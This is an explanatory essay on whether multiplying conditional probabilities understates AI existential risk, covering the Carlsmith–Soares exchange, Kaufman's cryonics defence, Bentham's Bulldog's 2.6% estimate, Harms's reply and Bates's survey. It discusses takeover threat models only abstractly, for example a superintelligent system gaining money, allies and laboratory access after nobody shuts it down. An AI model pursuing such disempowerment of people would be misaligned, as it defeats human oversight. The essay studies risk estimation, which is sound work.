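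Soares also argued that if the first one or two surprising steps on a list come true, there is probably "some underlying force driving a correlation between all the stages", which makes the later steps much more likely. In the Trump example, that force would be the strength of the candidate. He added that the future usually departs from anybody's list early on, so if it follows the list for a while, whoever wrote the list probably understood something, and there is less reason to hedge about the rest. The later conditional probabilities should become so high that splitting them into still more steps couldn't lower the total much.

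He then tested himself, guessing correctly that the six-step version would give him a lower total than the 77% he had got from three steps. His six estimates were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The first step is the same in both versions. He had given each of the other two steps 95%, but after he split them up, the pieces of each multiplied to about 90%.

Rounding may explain much of this. Soares chose his numbers to the nearest 5%, and the only two such numbers that multiply to 95% are 95% and 100%. Dividing the doubt evenly would require two figures of about 97.5%, which his rounding ruled out. The slip still shows that someone who knows about the bias and predicts it can be affected by it. But it lowered his total by only about a tenth, whereas his total was about fifteen times Carlsmith's. Soares thought a gap that large meant they disagreed about AI.

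Carlsmith had also restated his argument as an estimate of how likely humanity was to survive. Soares didn't think this helped, because in that version any one of several things is enough for survival. Someone who gives each of six such things a 50% chance will put survival at 63 in 64, the same as a 1 in 64 risk of catastrophe. Soares preferred a list of things that must all go right, like his own three requirements for survival. Carlsmith replied that some arguments do have many separate parts, and that a list should have as many steps as the argument has parts.

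### Why the later steps are hard to judge

An online critic of these estimates has suggested two reasons why people don't raise the later probabilities enough. One is that judgements about different steps often come from the same few habits of thought. A person who expects sudden jumps in most areas of life will tend to think that alignment is hard, because methods that work on today's systems could abruptly stop working. The same person will tend to think a takeover is likely, because an AI system's abilities could leap ahead of everyone's defences. Similarly, someone who thinks people rarely resist strong incentives will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. (In the estimates of people who reviewed Carlsmith's report, the critic found that high numbers for one step tended to go with high numbers for others.)

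An optimist who is asked to suppose that alignment has turned out to be very hard can easily change that one belief but keep the habit of thought that made such difficulty seem unlikely. That habit will then lower the optimist's estimate for the next step as well.

The other reason is that if three steps an optimist doubted come true, that is evidence for the worldview of whoever expected them, even if the optimist has never understood the reasoning behind it. There is usually such a rival worldview, because people tend to estimate AI risk when somebody else is worried about it. The critic compares the optimist to a trader who loses money betting against the market prices of Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days. The trader should then hesitate to bet against the price of Boeing, despite having learned nothing about aircraft, because the losses are a reason to trust the market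 more. Someone filling in a list of steps has to make the same adjustment before any prediction has failed, and so give more trust to people whose reasons still look wrong.

How much to adjust depends on what the other side expected. Many people who are optimistic about alignment also expect very powerful AI soon, so its arrival wouldn't be much evidence against their views. And unlike the market, which sets a single price for Boeing, people who are worried about AI disagree among themselves, so someone who decides to trust them more still has to choose which of them to trust.

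The critic also points to a mathematical result about *logical inductors*. A logical inductor is a model of an ideal reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. Roughly, no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a reasonably fast computer program prints an endless list of statements that are consistent with each other and with the reasoner's axioms. As the list goes on, the reasoner in effect comes to trust the program without knowing why it is right. The probability it gives each new statement, assuming all the earlier ones are true, approaches 100%, even if the statements have no logical connection with each other.

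Ordinary probability gives a simpler version of the idea. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that everything on an endless list is true. The chance that the first n items are all true then can't drop below 1%, however large n is. Because that chance can't keep falling by a large proportion, items far enough down the list must be almost certain given all the ones before them.

This has little bearing on a list of six steps, because the trust may develop much later. Suppose the person otherwise treats each item as a coin flip. After ten items have come true, the next has a 96% chance, but after five the sixth has only a 62% chance. The chance that all six steps come true is 2.5%, compared with 1.6% for six coin flips. The theorem about logical inductors doesn't specify how long the list must be either. If the statements are logically independent, a second program could print the same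 first six and then contradict the first program on everything that follows. The theorem applies to both programs, so it gives no reason to believe one over the other about the seventh statement.

A commenter on Carlsmith's report had a different worry, about what the final number means. The commenter admired the philosopher Nick Bostrom for examining one worldview at a time for mistakes, and thought that multiplying six probabilities instead lumps together parts of different worldviews. This is a fair description of the product of averages, which mixes one camp's view of alignment with the other camp's view of how governments respond. But it isn't an objection to using probabilities, since a person can average the worldviews' totals instead. Carlsmith answered that consistency is a low bar, because a story can be perfectly consistent and still very unlikely.

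### Safeguards that fail together

Philosophers have had a similar argument about lists of safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues treat their four ways of surviving AI as slices of Swiss cheese, a model from accident research. Each slice has holes, and a disaster happens only if something gets through every slice. The risk therefore depends partly on whether the holes line up.

Cappelen and colleagues say that the challenges facing each safeguard are "structurally independent" of those facing the others, but they also admit some overlap between alignment and oversight. Any safety method would have to be almost perfect to protect humanity for thousands of years, which counts against both. And if AI systems are in conflict with people over resources or power, their goals are a problem and they are harder to control. The paper's conditional probabilities can allow for this overlap, but only if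 whoever fills them in raises the later ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns, about safety measures in general, that having many checks or institutions does not prove that they are independent.

Grossi, who pointed out that oversight may rely on aligned AI, adds that attempting one safeguard can damage another. Suppose an AI accident frightens governments into cutting off research, but a powerful system appears anyway, mostly by improving itself. Researchers would then have only outdated methods for overseeing it. The system might also conclude from the attempted ban that humans are a threat to it. The failed ban would therefore make both alignment and oversight more likely to fail.

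Grossi's treatment of unknown safeguards shows how middling probabilities can lower the estimate in the same model. Giving "something else saves us" a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk to about 3.1%. If "something else" is instead counted as four possibilities, each with a 50% chance, the risk drops to 0.39%, or 1 in 256, even though nothing about AI has changed. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the unknown safeguards, and therefore probably none for the total.

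Other critics were more concerned that the estimates leave out some routes to catastrophe. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, questioned whether one working safeguard is enough to prevent it. Some risks build up gradually, as in a banking system where each bank holds a little less cash every year until a shock makes many of them fail. AI could weaken connected institutions in this way even if technical barriers kept any single system from becoming very powerful. If so, catastrophe doesn't require all four safeguards to fail, and multiplying their failure probabilities gives too low an estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that their definitions already cover such cases. On those definitions, if fairly weak AI systems drive humanity extinct over several centuries, they were powerful enough to do it, and the technical barriers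 have failed.

Dung had the opposite concern in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. Someone who lists ways to survive will probably miss a few and so put the risk too high. Someone like Carlsmith, who lists the steps of one kind of catastrophe, will miss other kinds and put it too low. Dung proposed using both methods, the first for an upper bound on the risk and the second for a lower bound. If the lower bound were above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but doubted that it overestimates the risk by much. They replied to four commentaries but not to Grossi's, and did not answer his point about dependent safeguards.

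Dung's upper bound is reliable only if the probabilities in it are properly conditional. Someone torn between the pessimist and the strong optimist should put the risk at 32.8%, but multiplying averages would give them a supposed maximum of 6.25%. The true risk is well above that unless the ways to survive that the estimate leaves out are very likely to work.

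## The reply that conditional probabilities already carry the dependence

Like Dung's upper bound, Carlsmith's 5% is only as accurate as its conditional probabilities. Defenders of conjunctive estimates think correct conditional probabilities fully answer Yudkowsky's objection, because by the chain rule they must give a correct product. Anything that links the steps, including uncertainty about which worldview is true, will already have raised or lowered the later probabilities. Raising the total to allow for the link would count it twice.

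On LessWrong, an online forum where much of this argument has taken place, one commenter joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares about the mistakes people make in applying the rule, but thought that many readers remembered only the name "multiple stage fallacy".

### What correct conditioning looks like

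In the five-step example, one worldview gives every step a 90% chance and the other gives every step 10%. The chain rule gives the correct 29.5% if the person updates the weights on the two worldviews at each step. Keeping the weights fixed gives 3.1%.

| Step | Weight on the pessimistic worldview, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
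| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% | 36.5% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90.0% | 29.5% |

The first step is nine times as likely in the pessimistic worldview as in the optimistic one. If a person supposes that it happened, their odds on the pessimistic worldview therefore rise from even to 9 to 1, a weight of 90%. The probability of the second step is then 90% of 90% plus 10% of 10%, or 82%. If they suppose that the second step happened too, the odds rise to 81 to 1, and from then on they reason almost exactly like a pessimist.

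So before writing down each number, a forecaster has to suppose that all the earlier steps happened, shift weight towards the worldviews that expected them, and average again with the new weights. The first shift matters most here. A forecaster who made only that shift would use 82% for each of the last four steps and get 22.6%, which is much closer to 29.5% than to 3.1%.

How a step came true also matters. The LessWrong commenter gave the example of a team that fixes three problems with its AI, each only after it appears. That record makes it less likely that the team will prevent a fourth. A team that had prevented the first three would deserve more confidence. If the step on the list is only "the team deals with early problems", the forecaster has to weigh both kinds of team by how likely each is.

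Correct conditional probabilities can differ considerably from plain averages. In the earlier three-step example, the undecided person's averages were 40% for difficult alignment, 65% for serious damage and 40% for disempowerment. If they suppose that alignment is difficult, their weight on the pessimistic worldview rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the probability of serious damage becomes 84%. If they also suppose that serious damage occurs, the weight rises to 94%, and the probability of disempowerment becomes 66%. Multiplying 40%, 84% and 66% gives the correct 22%.

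Carlsmith's conditional probabilities for these steps were also 40%, 65% and 40%. They would be exactly right for someone undecided between two milder worldviews, such as these invented ones.

| Step | Pessimistic worldview | Optimistic worldview | Plain average | Given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is much harder | 70% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Misaligned systems cause over $1 trillion of damage | 70% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
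| The damage grows into disempowerment | 42% | 7% | 24.5% | 40% |
| All three | 20.6% | 0.2% | 4.9% (product) | 10.4% (product) |

The average of 20.6% and 0.2% is 10.4%, so the conditional numbers leave nothing out. The product of the same three published figures can therefore be right for one forecaster and less than half of what it should be for another. To tell which case applies, a critic needs evidence of how the forecaster chose the figures.

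That evidence is mixed for Carlsmith. He changed his alignment estimate when he dropped the step about incentives, as someone who conditions would. But he told Soares he might revise his figure for disempowerment, which suggests he wasn't sure it already fully included the link with serious damage.

### Kaufman on cryonics and sales funnels

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman defended his cryonics estimate, which Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had listed things that could go wrong, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had missed the footnote explaining that each probability assumed nothing above it on the list had gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of a cryonics company are closely related, but his figure for bankruptcy covered only the cases where society survives and the company fails anyway.

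Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to absorb what they would imply. He had tried to do this when, for instance, he judged that simulating a frozen person's brain was unlikely to prove too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he called the difficulty of imagining such situations a real drawback of the method and a reason to take its predictions much less seriously.

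He also answered the complaints unrelated to conditioning. He had left out physical revival because the chemicals used to protect frozen tissue are so toxic that he put its chance below 0.1%. He admitted that his first version had included so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and said he had since corrected this. He had wanted cryonics to work, so he wasn't looking for a low number, and he had decided in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

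Kaufman supported the general method by pointing to conversion funnels. To estimate how many website visitors will buy something, a business lists the steps between visit and purchase, estimates the rate for each and multiplies them. He said that such estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly.

Sales funnels show that multiplying conditional probabilities can work even when the steps are strongly linked. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop's website. One hundred came to buy, and have an 80% chance of putting something in the basket and then an 80% chance of paying. The other 900 are browsing, and have a 10% chance at each step. In total, 170 people fill a basket and 73 of them pay. The shop therefore records that 17% of visitors fill a basket and 43% of those pay, and multiplying the two rates gives the correct overall figure of 7.3%. If the shop ignored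 the link and used 17% for both steps, it would get 2.9%.

The shop doesn't need to know that there are two kinds of visitor. It measures the second rate only among people who completed the first step, when most of the browsers have left, so the rate is already conditional. A forecaster has to do this conditioning by reasoning, because nobody can observe many civilisations developing powerful AI and count how many of those that found alignment difficult went on to suffer a disaster. The success of funnels is therefore good evidence for the formula but weak evidence that people can estimate its probabilities for AI.

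### Carlsmith's answers to Soares

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's example of an argument with many separate parts was a prediction that on New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone judging this prediction should break it into its parts and multiply their probabilities.

Even in this case, he thought the steps weren't completely independent. If you did win the lottery just before New Year, you would have reason to suspect that whoever made the prediction has some strange foresight, and perhaps to stay out of the sea. A milder example is a chief executive who describes an oddly specific plan for making a company succeed. The details are more likely to come true together than if a stranger had made them up, because the executive has the power to push for them.

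His advice was to find whatever links the steps and make it a step of its own. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a strong campaigner, a forecaster should ask that question first. In the model of Trump's nomination described earlier, he had a 10% chance of being strong, and a strong candidate had a 53% chance of passing all six stages, which contributes 5.3%. As Carlsmith pointed out, the forecaster must also allow for a weak candidate who wins anyway. Trump had a 90% chance of being weak, and a weak candidate had a 1.6% chance of passing all six stages, which adds 1.4%. The total is 6.7%, the same as before, but the forecaster no longer has to revise the weights after every stage.

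The advice works well if the common cause is a definite fact. A "fast takeoff" could become a step if the forecaster specified how much AI must improve and how quickly. But Carlsmith's best candidate for a link between the difficulty of alignment and the other steps was that Yudkowsky is right in general. That links the steps through what people know, and nobody could observe it directly the way they might observe a fast takeoff.

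The forecaster Nuño Sempere has proposed something close to this. One of his suggested lists for estimating AI risk starts with "We are right about this AGI stuff" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level general abilities), followed by whether this means that AGI is dangerous and will lead to extinction. The list makes the worldview the first step, but leaves out any catastrophe that happens even though "we" are wrong. Another of his lists includes that possibility, with one step for whether a given model of the risk is roughly correct and another for what the risk would be if it isn't.

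Sempere was uneasy that people around him seemed to treat Soares's criticism as settling the matter. When a list like Carlsmith's gives a low number, the method might be biased, or AI catastrophe might really require several separate things to go wrong. He thought the principled response was to give both explanations some probability, and he leaned towards the second. His own estimate of doom was about 10%. A forecaster following his suggestion would need to estimate the risk if the method is biased. Someone who gave equal weight to Carlsmith's 5% and a corrected figure of 11% would report 8%, but the result would be much higher if the corrected figure were close to Soares's 77%.

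Soares accepted Carlsmith's point about separate parts, but he saw no sign in the report of the considerable skill it takes to make conditional probabilities extreme enough. Carlsmith said that the three-step version was too short for anyone to accuse him of padding it. The steps are that AI arrives, alignment is a serious problem, and people fail to solve it. He thought reasonable people could have largely separate doubts about each step.

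### When a restatement drops the conditions

Other people's summaries of Carlsmith's argument can easily drop its conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the same six steps but treats them as unconditional claims, as he notes in a footnote. This does no harm in his paper, because he doesn't multiply probabilities. He argues that existing work hasn't shown that AI systems with many different goals would seek power to a catastrophic degree, and for that he only needs to know which claims the argument relies on.

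But a reader who put a probability on each of Thorstad's claims and multiplied them could get a badly wrong estimate. One claim is that some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. This can't happen unless the systems exist, so its unconditional probability already includes the chance that someone builds them. The unconditional probability that the problem will grow into full disempowerment already includes the chance of almost everything before it.

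If nearly all catastrophes go through every step, the unconditional probabilities of the six claims are the running products from Carlsmith's table: 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last figure is already the estimated probability of catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about 1 in 38,000, which is roughly 2,000 times too low because it counts the first step six times, the second five times and so on.

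A reader might instead take each claim to be only about its own subject, such as how hard alignment is or how well society responds to accidents. That avoids the repetition, but the probabilities are then plain averages over worldviews, and their product is too low for the reason given earlier. Under either reading, leaving out "given the earlier steps" changes the result.

### Five stages and 2.6%

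A more recent dispute concerns the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote the review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quoted earlier. He listed five ways to avoid a catastrophe from misaligned AI and estimated the probability of each, conditional on the others not having worked. The table reverses them, so each row is something that has to go wrong for the catastrophe to happen.

| What must go wrong | Probability, given the rows above | Running total |
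|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training leaves them catastrophically misaligned | 30% | 27% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods fail too | 30% | 8.1% |
| No near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 2.6% |

He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and didn't think he was committing it. If Trump had passed his first three stages, he wrote, it would have seemed very likely that he would pass the rest. But if people build AI agents, the agents are misaligned and there are no warning shots, it still doesn't seem anything like certain that everyone dies. (A warning shot is an alarming incident that falls short of catastrophe.)

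Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied that saying "this is conditional" doesn't make it so. He objected most strongly to a remark that "the outside view on each step" leaves considerable uncertainty. Taking the outside view means judging a case by its general type and ignoring its details. Harms imagined someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, provided it survived the years before. Together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that AI kills everyone within the century, even though 99% might feel like a sensible outside view of a year such as 2093, about which nobody knows much. He argued that someone who divides the question this finely has to think about the particular world in which each step would occur.

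Harms's most specific criticism concerns the two alignment stages. The first relies largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system to give responses that people rate highly. The second assumes that RLHF has failed. Yet the reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for optimism about better methods included using reinforcement learning to direct AI systems' drives and training them in many different environments. Harms thought this counted the same evidence twice. He suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

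Merging the two alignment stages into one at 91% wouldn't change the total, because two successive 30% chances of failure already multiply to 9%. But it might change the estimates people are willing to give. Someone who is 70% confident in alignment research as a whole could easily give 70% to each half without noticing that this implies 91% overall. With a single alignment stage at 70%, the total would be 8.6%.

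A hypothetical example shows how much the dependence could matter. Someone undecided between two worldviews gives the pessimistic one a 20% weight, and their plain averages match Bentham's Bulldog's five figures.

| What must go wrong | Pessimistic worldview (20%) | Optimistic worldview (80%) | Plain average | Given the rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the agents | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
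| Ordinary training fails | 90% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Better methods fail | 90% | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Nobody shuts the AI down | 80% | 30% | 40% | 75% |
| The AI is able to win | 96% | 76% | 80% | 95% |
| All five | 56% | 0.5% | 2.6% (product) | 11.6% (product) |

If ordinary training fails, this person should raise the weight on the pessimistic worldview from 20% to 60%, which doubles their estimate of the chance that better methods fail too. Bentham's Bulldog can reply that his figures belong in the last column, since he said they were conditional. But if the failure of ordinary training is evidence that alignment is harder in general, he must have been more than 70% confident in the better methods before assuming that ordinary training had failed. He may well have been, though Harms's evidence against this is that the reasons Bentham's Bulldog listed for the later stage look like reasons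 that would have applied before the earlier one failed.

One commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong copy of Harms's reply, disputed part of this criticism. The commenter argued that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" loosely, to mean current alignment methods in general, and that Harms had attacked an outdated technique. Harms accepted that he should have considered this and checked. Another commenter thought Bentham's Bulldog had used the term inconsistently, so Harms's reading had been fair.

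The broader meaning makes the first alignment stage easier to defend, because the stage no longer depends on one technique. But it makes double counting a bigger problem in the next stage. If all the best current methods have failed, a forecaster can't count any of them as a reason for optimism, and has to rely on methods that don't exist yet or on much better versions of the current ones.

Harms also thought a 60% chance of a shutdown after a near miss was far too high. For that to happen, the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted Bentham's Bulldog's own observation that five events with an 80% chance each have only about a one in three chance of all happening.

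This applies to survival the same kind of multiplication that Harms was criticising. People who notice a dangerous AI and unite against it are probably more likely to enforce a ban afterwards, so using 80% for every part may make a shutdown look too unlikely. Even if the chance of a shutdown were one in three, the total would rise only from 2.6% to 4.4%. Harms's objection to the last stage is more clearly about conditioning. Bentham's Bulldog suggested that an AI might need to run experiments too conspicuous to hide. Harms answered that by this stage the AI is superintelligent and nobody has stopped it, so it could presumably get money, allies and access to laboratories.

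He recommended replacing the five stages with two: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, things might turn out fine. He also noted that the list leaves out some routes to disaster, such as people deliberately misusing an AI that obeys them. Bentham's Bulldog had estimated the risk from other uses of AI separately, at about 8%, so his 2.6% didn't cover every kind of AI catastrophe.

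Harms and Bentham's Bulldog have also discussed the stages directly, and Bentham's Bulldog agreed that Harms had paraphrased them accurately. The host of Doom Debates put the multiple-stage charge to Bentham's Bulldog too, in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). The host later wrote under Harms's post that he had warned him about the fallacy but hadn't been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages. The charge is hard to prove against someone who says that every number is conditional.

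### Testing the total

The total risk must be at least as high as any one worldview's chance of being true times the risk if it is true. We can use this to check a conjunctive estimate without knowing how its author chose the steps. An estimate of 2.6% implies a chance of less than 3% for any worldview on which the same event is 90% likely, just as Carlsmith's 5% implied at most about 6.5% for Soares's view. Someone who thinks those chances are too small has to raise the total, even if every step looked reasonable.

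Bentham's Bulldog saw a version of this problem himself. He pointed out that high estimates pull harder on an average than low ones. If a person at 1% comes to think there is a 2% chance that the right figure is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero, their estimate goes up, to 1.5%. He also asked whether he could really be confident at ten to one that a researcher he respected was unreasonable to say 20%. (An estimate of 2.6% allows at most a 13% chance that the risk is 20%.)

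One of his answers was that an outside view of each step would still give a total close to his. That doesn't help, because the check is meant to test whether multiplying separately uncertain steps is sound. His other answers are stronger. He was wary of deferring to people who predict extinction, since doing so would have worked badly in the past. He also thought people with very high estimates had unusual views on several subjects. That is a reason to doubt the combination if the views are independent, but if they all follow from one belief about AI, someone who accepts that belief should find the combination much less surprising.

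A defender can also accept the small number. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely has to be confident about almost everything, including how governments will react, so that worldview might deserve less than 3% of the weight. Less extreme worldviews can get more. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 9% chance that both kinds of alignment method fail if someone builds the agents. If they do fail, his figures put the chance of catastrophe at 32%, because people might shut the AI down or it might be unable to win. He can therefore take the possibility that alignment is very hard fairly seriously and still end up at 2.6%.

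Harms would say that some of this optimism supports the book Bentham's Bulldog was reviewing. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and a ban after a near miss is a way to stop people from building it. If nobody shut the AI down, the other four stages would give an estimate of 6.5%. This is still far below what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, so most of their disagreement with Bentham's Bulldog must be about alignment.

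The check also constrains high estimates. Soares's 77% estimate leaves a 23% chance of avoiding catastrophe, so he can give at most about a 24% chance to a worldview in which the risk is only 5%.

A similar question arises for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. They defined it strictly, roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at no more than the cost of human labour. Like Carlsmith, they said that each probability was conditional on the earlier steps. But a total of 1% still implies at most a 2% chance that any worldview is right if it gives AI an even chance of meeting that definition by 2043.

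Some of the steps, such as avoiding a major war, have little to do with how AI works, and a forecaster can reasonably treat those as nearly separate. But inventing the software, running it cheaply and producing enough chips and robots are harder to separate, because AI that learns new jobs quickly could also help engineers with the hardware. AI has improved fast since 2023, and as of late 2026 the software steps look more likely than they did then. Someone who raises those numbers should raise the hardware ones too, since rapid progress in software is also evidence for the worldview in which the hardware follows sooner.

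## The case for treating steps as separate, and what survey answers show

Kaufman and Bentham's Bulldog defended their totals by saying that their later probabilities already allowed for the earlier steps. In 2022, Alex Bates, who also writes as Froolow, made the bolder claim that people's estimates of the steps are close enough to independent for a forecaster to take each one from a different person. Bates also collected step-by-step answers from dozens of people, which can be used to measure how much this mixing changes the result.

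### Forecasts assembled from different people

Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong and similar sites, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He adapted Carlsmith's steps by asking respondents to assume that someone invents AGI, with no 2070 deadline, and by adding a step that excluded catastrophes people deliberately order an AI to cause.

| Step, given the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
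|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
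| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates thought the 18.7% hid how much the respondents disagreed, so he borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to the question of why we see no aliens. A computer picks a respondent at random and takes their answer to the first step, then picks again at random for the second step, and so on. Multiplying the six answers gives one "synthetic" forecast. Bates generated 5,000 of these. About half were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. His headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the forecasts.

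If everyone answered every question, the chance that a synthetic forecast takes all six answers from the same person would be about 1 in 130 million. Nearly every forecast therefore combines some people's views on alignment with other people's views on disempowerment. This is like choosing a worldview at random for each step.

### Bates's reasons for independence

Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated steps. His example was that copying a human brain in software might turn out to be the best route to AGI. Alignment might then be easy, because the system would already have human values. The chance of inventing AGI would be linked to the chance of aligning it, so it would no longer be valid to draw the two answers separately.

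One commenter pressed the point with two imaginary forecasters, one optimistic about every step and the other pessimistic about every step. Bates agreed that this was the strongest argument against his method, but he thought the steps were independent enough in practice. As far as he knew, nobody had made a strong theoretical case that any particular pair of steps goes together. He had seen people suggest that if AI is more revolutionary than expected, people will be keener to deploy it and less able to stop it. (Carlsmith's exchange with Soares the year before had included a few other candidates, such as a fast takeoff.)

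Bates also calculated the correlation between the answers for each pair of steps in his survey. A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. Few of the correlations were statistically significant, and most of those involved the alignment step. He conceded that more of the correlations were positive than negative, which was some evidence that people tend to be optimistic or pessimistic in general.

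But weak correlations can matter when there are many of them. Six steps make 15 pairs, and with 42 respondents a correlation must be at least about 0.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Suppose every pair has a correlation of 0.2, and the answers to each step have a standard deviation half their average. Most of these correlations would not be significant in a survey of this size. Together, though, they would make the average of the products 75% higher than the product of the averages, even before counting links among three or more steps.

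As another check, Bates merged steps that might be inseparable, leaving four to draw instead of six. The geometric mean hardly changed, though very low totals became less common. He took this as evidence that correlations between some steps don't alter the general conclusion.

However, correlation between steps barely affects a geometric mean. Each person's total is the product of their six answers, and multiplying all the totals together gives the same number whether we keep each person's answers together or shuffle them among people. The geometric mean of the totals is therefore the same too. Bates used odds, so this is only approximately true for his survey, but the approximation is good when most totals are small. His geometric mean would probably have changed little after merging, even if the steps were strongly linked.

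### Keeping each person's answers together

Another commenter suggested a more direct test, which Bates carried out. If the answers to different steps were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own six answers should give about the same range of totals as the synthetic forecasts.

| | Each person's own answers | Synthetic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

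He concluded that correlation might be roughly halving his result. He didn't think this invalidated his estimate, because he thought the uncertainty about AI risk spanned at least a factor of ten.

The gap between the two means is the averaging error described earlier. The 17.3% is an average of products, because each person's answers are multiplied together before averaging. The 9.6% estimates the product of the six average answers, because the computer draws each step separately and the mean of enough synthetic forecasts must approach that product. A commenter predicted this, and Bates got 9.74% when he multiplied the ordinary averages. The small difference between 9.6% and 9.74% comes from random variation and from questions that some people left blank. Scrambling the answers lowered the mean by a factor of about 1.8.

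The rest of the drop, a factor of six from 9.6% to 1.6%, comes from replacing the arithmetic mean with a geometric mean. If Bates had kept each respondent's answers together but still used a geometric mean, he would have reported 2.3%. His assumption of independence therefore explains only a small part of his low headline figure, and most of the dispute about that figure is about which kind of average to use.

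The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few very low answers. Ten respondents gave at least one answer below 10%, and one of them gave four. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

The test also casts doubt on a comparison that had reassured Bates. People's direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%, close to the 18.7% he got by multiplying the steps. But he had averaged each step across people before multiplying. Multiplying each person's own answers first, then combining the results as the direct estimates were combined, with a geometric mean of odds, gives 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. A few tiny products probably account for some of this gap, and some people may have had in mind catastrophes that skip a step. Still, the gap is in the direction that Yudkowsky's complaint predicts.

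### Carlsmith's reviewers

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities, which he put in a public table. Nine of them gave a definite number for each of the six steps. The last column below shows the product of each reviewer's answers.

| Reviewer | Systems possible | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | All six |
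|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
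| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Average | 61.9% | 67.2% | 52.2% | 57.6% | 53.3% | 83.8% | 11.2% |

Multiplying the six averages in the bottom row gives 5.6%, while the average of the nine totals is 11.2%. For someone who thinks each reviewer is equally likely to be right, 11.2% is the correct figure, and averaging step by step gives half of it.

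With only nine people, one or two can change the result a lot. Kokotajlo accounts for more than two-fifths of the 11.2%, and Thorstad is far more optimistic than anyone else. Without these two, the product of averages is 5.7% and the average of products is 8.2%, so the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.4.

The strongest correlation is between answers on alignment and disempowerment, at 0.91 across the nine reviewers, or 0.86 without Thorstad. Critics of conjunctive estimates would expect this link most. People who think alignment is hard also tend to think humans would fail to stop a misaligned system, even though everyone answers the disempowerment question on the assumption that alignment is hard.

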